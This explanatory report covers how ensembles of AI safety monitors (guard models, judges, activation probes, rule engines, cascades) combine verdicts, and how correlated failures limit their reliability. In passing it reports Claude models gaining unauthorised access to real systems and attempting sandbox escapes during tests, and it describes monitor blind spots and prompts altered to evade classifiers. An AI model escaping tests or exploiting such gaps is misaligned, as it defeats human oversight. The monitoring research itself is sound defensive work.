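# Ensembles of models as safety monitors: how they catch unsafe outputs and how reliable they are

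## What a safety monitor is and how its reliability is measured

A safety monitor is a model or program that checks what another AI system writes or does and returns a verdict or a score. The systems it checks are mostly language models, which write the text in chatbots, and agents, which are language models that can also use software to do things like send messages, change code or move money. Developers train these systems to refuse harmful requests, but determined users can still get around the training, and monitors are meant to catch the harmful text and actions that result. Developers often run several monitors at once, as an ensemble, and combine their verdicts into one decision.

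Suppose an agent handles a company's bills. When a supplier's invoice arrives by e-mail, the agent proposes to pay it. A monitor then compares the proposal with a record, such as the invoice or the company's own list of vendors, and returns "ok", which releases the payment, or "bad", which stops it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied this case. The monitor can be a language model, a set of fixed rules or a person, and it can err by approving a fraudulent payment or by blocking one that the company owes.

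Monitoring a chatbot's answer involves much the same steps, except that the answer arrives piece by piece. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which a second model rates the safety of the text so far after each piece. An alarm goes off the first time the rating crosses a fixed threshold. The alarm can halt the answer, pass it to a stronger checker or call in a human.

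### What each kind of monitor reads

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It reads the policy's list of forbidden categories along with the conversation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a test of several guard models, instructs them to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second. It uses one version of the instruction for the user's message and another for the reply. Operators who want a score instead of a word can use the probability that the model assigns to "safe". The guard model in *SingGuard* (2026) comes with more than 80 risk types, and operators can change the policy while the model is in service by narrowing or widening this list or adding their own rules.

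A general-purpose language model can also act as a safety monitor with only a prompt, and researchers then usually call it a judge. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes two ways to get a score from a judge. The judge can immediately answer 1 or 0, and the probability of "1" is the score. Or it can reason first and then give a rating from 0 to 100. The rating is used because, after reasoning, the probability of a final 1 or 0 no longer reflects the model's confidence. Ratings that a model writes out tend to be coarse. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated almost 40,000 e-mails for phishing but used only 11 different values. Judges can also be expensive, since one as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of a request.

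A probe avoids most of that cost because it is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best ones did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into Gemini. But probes are fragile, and older designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

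How well probes detect harm compared with monitors that read the text is less settled than how much they cost to run. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of agents at work, against 72.7% for a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The comparison probably favours the probe, which was trained on over a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with text classifiers trained on the same data and found that the probes only matched the better classifier. The activation-based monitor that the study set out to examine caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a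 reason not to expect more from probes in principle, which is that the model computes its activations from the text, so they hold no information that an ideal reader of the same text could not work out. Real readers are not ideal, though, and a probe may reach the same result with less data or less computing.

A model can also check its own output. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes a self-examination method in which a stock refusal replaces the reply if the model judges it harmful. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) found that even a model without extensive safety training could tell its harmful partial answers from its harmless ones reasonably well. But because the same model writes and checks the reply, whatever led it to write something harmful may also lead it to approve it.

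Rule engines involve no such judgement. The one in *NOMOS* (2026) checks the agent's proposed tool call and its arguments against a store of recorded facts, then returns "allow" or "block" together with the rule it applied. Only tool results and the user's own messages can add facts to the store, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. Rule engines can still fail, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) lists the causes as a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a layer of 174 text patterns missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection its developers had used to patch it, but 52.9% in an outside collection covering areas such as cloud systems and databases.

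### Blocking and reviewing afterwards

The payment monitor acts before the money moves. Many monitors do not act in time to stop anything, and some do not need to. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library, can run probes inline or asynchronously. In inline mode, the model waits for the probe, which can stop it before it generates the next token (a word or piece of a word). In asynchronous mode, the probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the text may already be out by the time the probe raises an alarm. An operator who chooses inline mode also has to decide whether to let the text through or stop it when the probe takes too long.

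Some monitors check a reply at intervals while the user is already reading it. These catch harm that is not visible in the prompt, but *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes that the user is exposed to some of the harmful content before the reply is stopped. The delay can be long. When Schirmer and colleagues used monitors to detect errors in step-by-step mathematics, the quicker ones raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution.

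An agent may do damage before a late alarm is raised. In July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It then added a classifier that blocks an attempt to break out of the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Later review is still useful because it can find patterns that appear only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of automated influence operations, in which each message may look harmless on its own.

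### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

A monitor that returns a score needs a threshold, the score above which a case counts as unsafe. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a false positive from June 2026. A writer for the newsletter asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safety filter moved the conversation to a weaker model, though the question later got a normal answer.

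A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything detects 100% of unsafe outputs. A stricter threshold for flagging reduces false positives but misses more unsafe outputs. In the e-mail test by Bista and colleagues, a stricter threshold cut Claude's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and its detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, false positives fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and detection from 88.7% to 56.4%. There were only ten distinct scores, so no threshold in between was available. Most of the "phishing" in this test was ordinary spam, so the figures are better evidence about thresholds than about phishing detection. The comparison by Alfano and colleagues is informative because they set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless records.

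Five percent of what, though? A monitor that checks an agent ten times during one task has ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a safe action has false-positive rate *p* and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gao points out that this is 40% for *p* = 5% and *n* = 10. For twenty checks it is 64%. Alfano and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a whole record as one case. A study also has to define what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges answered "review", meaning a human should look, on 47 of 560 actions that it should have blocked. Those answers are catches if someone does look and misses otherwise, and changing the convention reversed five of the study's conclusions.

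Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, a single number that doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

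AUROC is fine for comparing how well monitors rank cases, but it can badly mislead about how well they work as alarms. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Other monitors in the same test, set for 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. By Gao's own standard, 38 cases are slightly too few to support a firm detection rate, but the same problem can affect other monitors because AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that no operator would tolerate. A few safe cases with very high scores hardly lower AUROC, yet they can push the usable threshold above the scores of most unsafe cases.

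### When unsafe outputs are rare

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and a monitor checks them all with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 10,089 alarms and 90 of them are right, a precision of 0.9%. In general, if a share *π* of outputs is unsafe, *r* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

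precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Better detection would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 unsafe outputs would be right in only 1% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one safe output in 11,000.

Whether one in 10,000 is a realistic share depends heavily on what the monitor watches. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own internal coding sessions and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about 100 per million, though alerts are not the same as unsafe sessions. For requests from the public, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the malicious share at roughly 8% of real traffic, and at that share 89% of the alarms from the monitor in the table would be correct. Tests that mix safe and unsafe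 cases about equally don't show how much precision depends on the share of unsafe cases. The precision of Bista and colleagues' own phishing classifier fell from 99.2% on such a mix to 70.7% when they cut phishing to 2% of the mail, although its detection rate and false-positive rate did not change.

The arithmetic also distorts estimates of how common violations are. Treating the flagged share in the table as the true share would overestimate the problem a hundredfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes more generally that when violations are rare, this kind of error depends mostly on the false-positive rate and much less on the detection rate.

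Very low false-positive rates are hard even to verify. According to Gao, an operator needs at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) independent safe cases before any threshold can guarantee, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that the false-positive rate is at most *α*. For a 5% rate at 95% confidence, 59 cases are enough. For the 0.009% rate above, at the same confidence, the minimum is about 33,000, and the cases must resemble the traffic the monitor will receive in use.

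People have to review false alarms, and those who see many of them may start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. The company does not say that the number of false alarms caused these mistakes.

### Why developers run several monitors

Some reasons for combining monitors are practical. Anthropic runs different classifiers side by side because each looks for a different kind of harm. A probe that uses little compute can also screen everything and pass only the doubtful cases to a judge that uses more. But the main hope is that one monitor will catch what another misses, which requires members that "fail on different inputs" (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026).

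If monitors miss cases independently, their miss rates multiply. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked and one of the judges missed 10.5%, so together they would miss about 1.4%. In the table, adding a second monitor as good as the first would reduce undetected unsafe outputs from ten in a million to one. Multiplying the rates gives too low a figure when errors are correlated, meaning that a miss by one monitor makes a miss by the other more likely. For example, if three monitors check the supplier's payment against the same forged invoice and one misses the forgery, the other two probably will too.

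## Ways of combining several monitors

An ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' verdicts into one decision, and its error rates depend heavily on that rule. For example, three monitors might check every output, each with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Their errors are assumed, for now, to be independent.

### Counting flags

The any-flag rule blocks an output if at least one monitor flags it. The ensemble misses an unsafe output only if all three monitors miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so its detection rate is 99.2%. But the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%, because a safe output must pass all three monitors. If the ensemble blocks only when all three monitors flag, the false-positive rate falls to 0.02³ = 0.0008%, but the detection rate also falls, to 0.8³ = 51.2%. A majority rule, which blocks on two or more flags, beats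 a single monitor on both measures, with a detection rate of 89.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.12%.

All three are versions of the *k*-of-*n* rule, which blocks when at least *k* of *n* monitors flag. If each monitor flags with probability *p*, the ensemble blocks with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* monitors out of *n*. For unsafe outputs *p* is the detection rate, and for safe ones it is the false-positive rate. A higher *k* means more misses and fewer false alarms. In a million outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, the expected numbers are:

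| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Unsafe outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor | 80% | 2% | 20 | 19,998 |
| Any flag | 99.2% | 5.9% | 0.8 | 58,802 |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.12% | 10.4 | 1,184 |
| All must flag | 51.2% | 0.0008% | 48.8 | 8 |

An operator with enough reviewers for 1,200 alarms but not for 59,000 might choose the majority rule and accept ten misses.

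The any-flag rule makes most sense when the monitors look for different things. *LLMGuard* (Goyal, Hira and colleagues, 2024) presented an early tool of this type, with separate detectors for particular behaviours and topics. If one monitor looks for leaked personal data and another for violence, a majority vote would wrongly count the first monitor's failure to flag a violent passage as evidence that the passage is safe.

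When the members all judge the same thing, voting can reduce erratic verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often safety judges flip their verdict on a clear case after a change that should make no difference. A majority verdict can flip only if at least half the judges flip on the same case. The study's four judges mostly flipped on different cases, so a panel should be steadier than its members, but the study did not test a panel.

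Voting can also let each member use a looser threshold. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) has detectors at several layers of one model vote on whether an input contains planted instructions. If each of *m* detectors raises a false alarm on a share *β* of safe inputs, and the ensemble needs flags from a larger share *q* of them, its false-positive rate is at most

exp(−2*m*(*q* − *β*)²)

With 20 detectors, a quorum of half and *β* = 10%, the bound is 0.17%. The formula requires the detectors' errors to be independent, which is a strong assumption when they read the same text through the same model.

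### Averaging scores

Counting flags discards information when the monitors return scores. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as one flag. Averaging keeps the difference, so an ensemble with scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9 averages 0.6 and flags an output that would pass a majority vote. Averaging can also miss an unsafe output that one monitor correctly flagged, since scores of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1 average only 0.38.

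The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensor networks typically detect more when they combine scores than when they combine yes-or-no decisions. Scores take more bandwidth and power to send, which matters for battery-powered sensors but hardly at all for monitors in a data centre.

A bigger problem is that different monitors' scores may not mean the same thing. Most ensembles of language-model judges take an average or a majority vote, according to *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026). But the same rating from a lenient judge and a strict one can indicate different quality, and a judge that rates at random counts as much in a plain average as a good one. An operator with some labelled cases can calibrate the scores, so that about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 are unsafe. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a small set of labels is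 usually more useful for calibrating every judge than for picking out the most accurate ones.

A weighted average gives reliable monitors more influence. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the weights can come from a probability model, from fitting to labelled data or from a rule of thumb, and that rules of thumb need testing under realistic conditions. One set of weights may not suit every kind of harm. Ahn notes that a judge's reliability varies sharply with what it is asked to rate, so the best judge of a text's coherence may be one of the worst judges of its relevance.

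### Weighting by likelihood ratio

In theory, the best way to weight the verdicts is by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting them on an unsafe output divided by the probability of getting them on a safe one. For each of the three example monitors, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a pass has a ratio of 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. If the monitors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply. One flag and two passes give 1.7, two flags and a pass give 327, and three flags give 64,000.

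Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off gives the highest possible detection rate for a given limit on the false-positive rate. The cut-off is set so that the false-positive rate equals that limit.

For yes-or-no verdicts, engineers call the resulting formula the Chair–Varshney rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule is a weighted vote. A monitor with detection rate *r* and false-positive rate *f* contributes

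log(*r* / *f*) if it flags, and log((1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)) if it passes

and the ensemble blocks when the total exceeds the cut-off. If all the monitors are equally good, the total depends only on the number of flags, and counting loses nothing.

When monitors differ in accuracy, counting flags can rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose one strong monitor detects 90% of unsafe outputs with 1% false positives, and two weak monitors each detect 60% with 20% false positives. If their errors are independent, a flag from the strong monitor alone gives a likelihood ratio of 90 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 in favor of the output being unsafe. Flags from only the two weak monitors give 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is very weak evidence that the output is safe. A majority vote would pass the first output and block the second.

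The likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds that an output is unsafe, so it also shows how many monitors must agree before a rare event becomes probable. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe and only one of the three equal monitors flags an output, the probability that it is unsafe rises to only 0.02%. Two flags raise it to 3% and three to 86%.

The Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only if the errors are independent and the operator knows every monitor's error rates. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated verdicts, but the extended rule needs a correlation for every pair of monitors and every larger group. Ten monitors require 1,013 correlations on unsafe outputs and as many on safe ones, which is too many to estimate from a few hundred labelled cases.

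Choosing the monitors' thresholds and the combination rule together is even harder. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, show that even when the monitors' errors are independent, the designer has to consider every rule under which an extra flag never unblocks an output. There are 168 of these rules for four monitors and 7,581 for five. When the errors are dependent, the problem is generally intractable.

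### Estimating the weights without labels

Operators often lack the labelled cases needed to measure monitors' error rates. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate error rates from the observers' verdicts alone. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may not be available.

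The method starts by guessing whether each output is unsafe, for example by taking the majority verdict. It compares each monitor's verdicts with these guesses to estimate that monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability that each output is unsafe, giving more weight to monitors with lower estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

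Ahn objects that Dawid–Skene estimation needs too much data. On a scale with *K* points, it estimates a *K* × *K* table for each judge, and a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry. The objection is weaker for "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, because the table then reduces to two rates per monitor. The rarity of unsafe outputs is a worse problem for safety monitors. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a sample of 10,000 contains about one unsafe output, which is too few to estimate a monitor's detection rate.

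The method also assumes that monitors err independently once the true answer is fixed. If two of three monitors make the same mistakes, the method can overestimate their reliability and underestimate that of the third, even when the third is right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested the effect with six language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. A simple majority vote agreed with the human label on 69% of comments, and a vote with weights estimated without labels agreed on 72%. Two methods that also estimated how the judges' votes depended on one another reached 77% and 79%.

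This suggests that accounting for dependence between the judges can matter more than weighting them by reliability. The test was harder than ordinary moderation because half of the comments had been judged toxic by between a quarter and three quarters of the human annotators. The figures don't show whether the gain came from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

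The any-flag rule detected the most unsafe outputs in the three-monitor example, but it also raised the most false alarms. A single monitor would also detect more if its operator accepted 5.9% false positives instead of 2%. Adding a monitor under this rule can never lower the false-positive rate. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that the joint rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates. It equals the largest if the monitor with the highest rate also flags every output that the others falsely flag, and the sum if no two monitors falsely flag the same output. For the three monitors, the joint rate is therefore between 2% and 6%.

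A fair comparison therefore holds the joint false-alarm rate fixed. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted rate by the number of monitors, so three monitors with a joint limit of 2% get 0.67% each. The joint rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates, so the limit holds no matter how the errors are correlated. The Šidák correction allows each monitor a slightly higher rate, 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*k*) for a joint limit *α* and *k* monitors, but is exact only if the false alarms are independent.

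How much detection the stricter thresholds cost depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart for each monitor to detect 80% at a false-positive rate of 2%. If the operator then resets the thresholds so that every ensemble also has a joint rate of 2%, the detection rates are:

| Rule | Detection rate at 2% false positives |
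|---|---:|
| One monitor | 80% |
| Any flag | 96.2% |
| All must flag | 96.7% |
| Majority | 98.8% |
| Average score | 99.8% |

So nearly all of the earlier gap between the any-flag and all-must-flag rules came from their different thresholds. Averaging does best because it is the likelihood-ratio rule for independent, equally good monitors with scores like these. The figures assume independent errors, and correlated misses would reduce the gain from every rule.

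Published gains from adding monitors often don't account for the extra false alarms. Leong took 49 prompts that had been altered to get past one safety classifier, and raised an alarm if another classifier's score differed enough from the first one's. The best single additional classifier caught 46 of the prompts (93.9%), the best pair caught 48 (98.0%), and adding a third caught no more. Leong set each alarm to go off on 5% of clean inputs and did not tighten it for the pair, so the pair could give false alarms on anywhere from 5% to 10% of clean inputs. Leong therefore treats the gain as an upper bound.

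### Cascades

A panel runs every monitor on every output, which gets expensive when the members are large language models. A cascade saves money by running them in stages:

1. A cheap monitor scores every output.
2. Outputs with low scores go through without further checks.
3. The rest go to a more expensive monitor, which makes the final decision.

In some cascades, the first stage also blocks outputs with very high scores and escalates only the uncertain ones. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), for example, uses increasingly complex versions of one probe as its stages, and an output moves to the next stage only if its estimated probability of harm is not close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer required little computation and rejected the great majority of negative examples.

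If the first stage costs *c*₁ per output, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of outputs goes on to the second, the expected cost per output is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

*StepShield* (2026) first checks each step an agent takes with text patterns, which cost practically nothing to run, and sends the steps they don't settle to a judge that costs $0.0003 per step. The patterns settled 74.2% of the steps, so checking 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents instead of 30. A more capable first stage saves less. *CT0* (2026) shows that a cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything only if *e*, the share of inputs escalated, is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per input of the first and second stages. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the cascade costs about 43% as much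 as the second stage alone.

The saving leads to more misses, because an unsafe output that the first stage passes never reaches the second. The cascade's detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the first stage escalates, multiplied by the share of those escalated outputs that the second stage flags. If only the second stage can block, the cascade follows the all-must-flag rule, and two of the example monitors in sequence would detect 64% of unsafe outputs.

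Operators therefore set the first threshold low. With the bell curves described above, a first stage that escalates 20% of safe outputs also escalates 98% of unsafe ones. The cascade then detects 78% of unsafe outputs, almost as many as the second monitor alone, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

A cascade with a weak first stage can do far worse on unfamiliar cases than its second stage would alone. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades with this structure on web requests rather than on a model's outputs. Each first stage forwarded the 20% of requests it ranked most suspicious. The second stage alone flagged 99% of attacks from one family that was missing from the training data. The cascade flagged 79% of them with a small language model as the first stage and 19% with a simpler statistical model.

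In one cascade, a first stage of rules built without attack examples kept detection at 89% or more on every attack family left out of training. But the cascade caught only 29% of recent exploits of one type. The rules had given 80% of those exploits a score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless traffic.

Such losses are easy to overlook because no one checks the outputs that the first stage passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a first stage with badly calibrated confidence may keep hard cases it cannot handle, lowering accuracy without anyone noticing. Sending a random sample of the passed outputs to the second stage would reveal some of these misses, though the sample would have to be large if unsafe outputs are rare.

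The older work on sensors also covers a serial arrangement that avoids this problem. Each detector passes its decision to the next, which also observes every case itself before deciding. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that the best serial arrangement of two detectors does at least as well as the best parallel one. The proof doesn't apply to a cascade that saves money by sending only a minority of cases to its second stage.

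### Making the members differ

Developers can't make monitors fail independently just by choosing a rule for combining their outputs, so they try to choose monitors that differ, most obviously by using models from different families. Leong measured how far four classifiers' scores diverged on prompts altered to fool one of them, and found no clear benefit from mixing families. The largest average divergence was between two classifiers of the same family. Four models are too few to show that family is irrelevant, but the result does show that choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors.

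Training data may explain part of this. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they acquire common biases from it, which makes full independence impossible. Developers who train their own guard models can at least give each one different examples and labels. A cheaper option is to run one model with several prompts, such as one that asks whether an output breaks the policy and another that asks what harm it could do. That may help with errors caused by the wording of a prompt, but not with gaps in the model's knowledge, which all the verdicts will share.

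Another option is to pair a monitor that reads text with a probe that reads activations. Both ultimately depend on the same text, but they may fail for different reasons.

Monitors in an ensemble can also check different evidence. Changing the monitors' models, prompts or training may not help them catch the forged invoice, because the invoice itself may contain no sign of forgery. A monitor that compares the bank account on the invoice with the company's own vendor list might catch it. Some designs therefore count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

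## What theory says about monitors that fail together

The oldest mathematical argument for asking several judges instead of one is a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* names competence and independence as its premises about the voters. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The majority's probability of being right then rises toward 1 as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties). If *p* is 80%, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 98.8% in a group of eleven.

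The proof considers adding two voters, who can change the result only when the margin is one vote. They turn a wrong result into a right one with probability proportional to (1 − *p*)*p*², and a right one into a wrong one with probability proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)². The first is larger exactly when *p* is above one half. When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the group less accurate.

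For monitors, the competence condition has to hold on unsafe outputs considered separately. Suppose a monitor flags 40% of unsafe outputs and 1% of safe ones. If unsafe outputs are rare, it judges almost 99% of all outputs correctly. But if several such monitors err independently, a majority vote of three detects only 35% of unsafe outputs, and a majority vote of eleven detects 25%.

Independence also has to hold separately for safe and unsafe cases. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, points out that an earlier method for grading classifiers without labels mistakenly multiplied their overall error rates. For example, two monitors might each miss 20% of unsafe cases and falsely flag 2% of safe ones, with independent errors within each group. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, each would have an overall error rate of 11%. Multiplying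 those rates gives a 1.2% chance that both err on the same case, but the actual rate is 2.0%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue, in *Jury Theorems*, that the two conditions, voters' competence and their independence, are in fundamental tension. This could arise with monitors because the things that make them good at spotting a harm, such as the same written policy and the same well-known examples, also give them the same gaps. They conclude that the claim that "huge groups are infallible" results from unjustified premises, but that the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds. How much more reliable depends on how often the members err together. If every monitor is a copy of the first, a majority vote of eleven detects the same 80% that one monitor does.

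### When two monitors miss the same case

For two monitors, the share of unsafe cases that both miss follows exactly from their miss rates and the correlation between their misses. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses an unsafe case and 0 when it catches it, and define *E*₂ the same way for the second. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of their product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation *ρ* is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

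joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one monitor misses 10% of unsafe cases and another misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.5% of unsafe cases. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ* = 0.4, both miss about 3.1%, or about six times as many.

The miss rates alone also set limits, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

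The upper limit holds because the monitors cannot both miss a case that the better one catches. The lower limit is above zero only when the miss rates add up to more than 100%, which makes some overlap unavoidable. In the example, the joint miss rate can be anything from 0% to 5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same pair of rates to show that the joint rate can be ten times what it would be if the errors were independent, without either model becoming less accurate.

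Here *ρ* can't exceed 0.69, because two monitors with different miss rates can't be perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.4 is 58% of that maximum, so it is stronger than it may look. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide each pair's correlation by its maximum when they compare pairs. The average correlations they measured between language models judging the same claims ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42.

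Correlation matters most when the monitors are good. If two monitors have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that the second misses a case the first has missed is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). With *ρ* = 0.4, that chance stays above 40% however small *p* becomes. Two monitors that each miss 1% of cases would both miss 0.01% if they were independent, but they both miss 0.41% at *ρ* = 0.4. Improving both monitors from a 10% miss rate to 1% therefore cuts the joint miss rate elevenfold if the correlation stays at 0.4, compared with a hundredfold if the monitors were independent.

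A second monitor still helps when its failures are correlated with the first one's. In the example with *ρ* = 0.4, adding it cuts misses from 10% to 3.1%, a drop of more than two thirds. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes, positive correlation shrinks the gain without removing it, and there is some gain whenever the second monitor blocks anything that the first lets through. This assumes that the first monitor's threshold stays the same. Changing it to flag fewer outputs, in order to limit joint false alarms, can cancel a small gain.

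Pairing a monitor with the least correlated partner can let more unsafe cases through if that partner misses more on its own. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of unsafe cases, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Together they miss 2.2%. Replacing the second with a monitor that has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first but misses 20% raises the joint miss rate to 2.7%.

### Larger ensembles and shared blind spots

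The two-monitor formula has a rough counterpart for larger groups, which treats correlated monitors as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *k* monitors return scores, each score has an error with variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The sum of the errors has variance *kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρσ*², so their average has variance

*σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

The average of *n* independent errors has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of monitors:

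*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

This is the Kish formula, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 monitors | 9 monitors | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, then, tripling a panel from three to nine adds less than one independent monitor's worth of information.

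The formula assumes that all pairs of monitors are about equally correlated. If eight of nine monitors are copies of one another and the ninth is independent of them, the average correlation is 0.78 and the formula gives 1.2 effective monitors. That is right for a plain average, in which the eight copies get eight-ninths of the weight. But an operator who noticed the pattern could give the eight copies together the same weight as the ninth and have two effective monitors.

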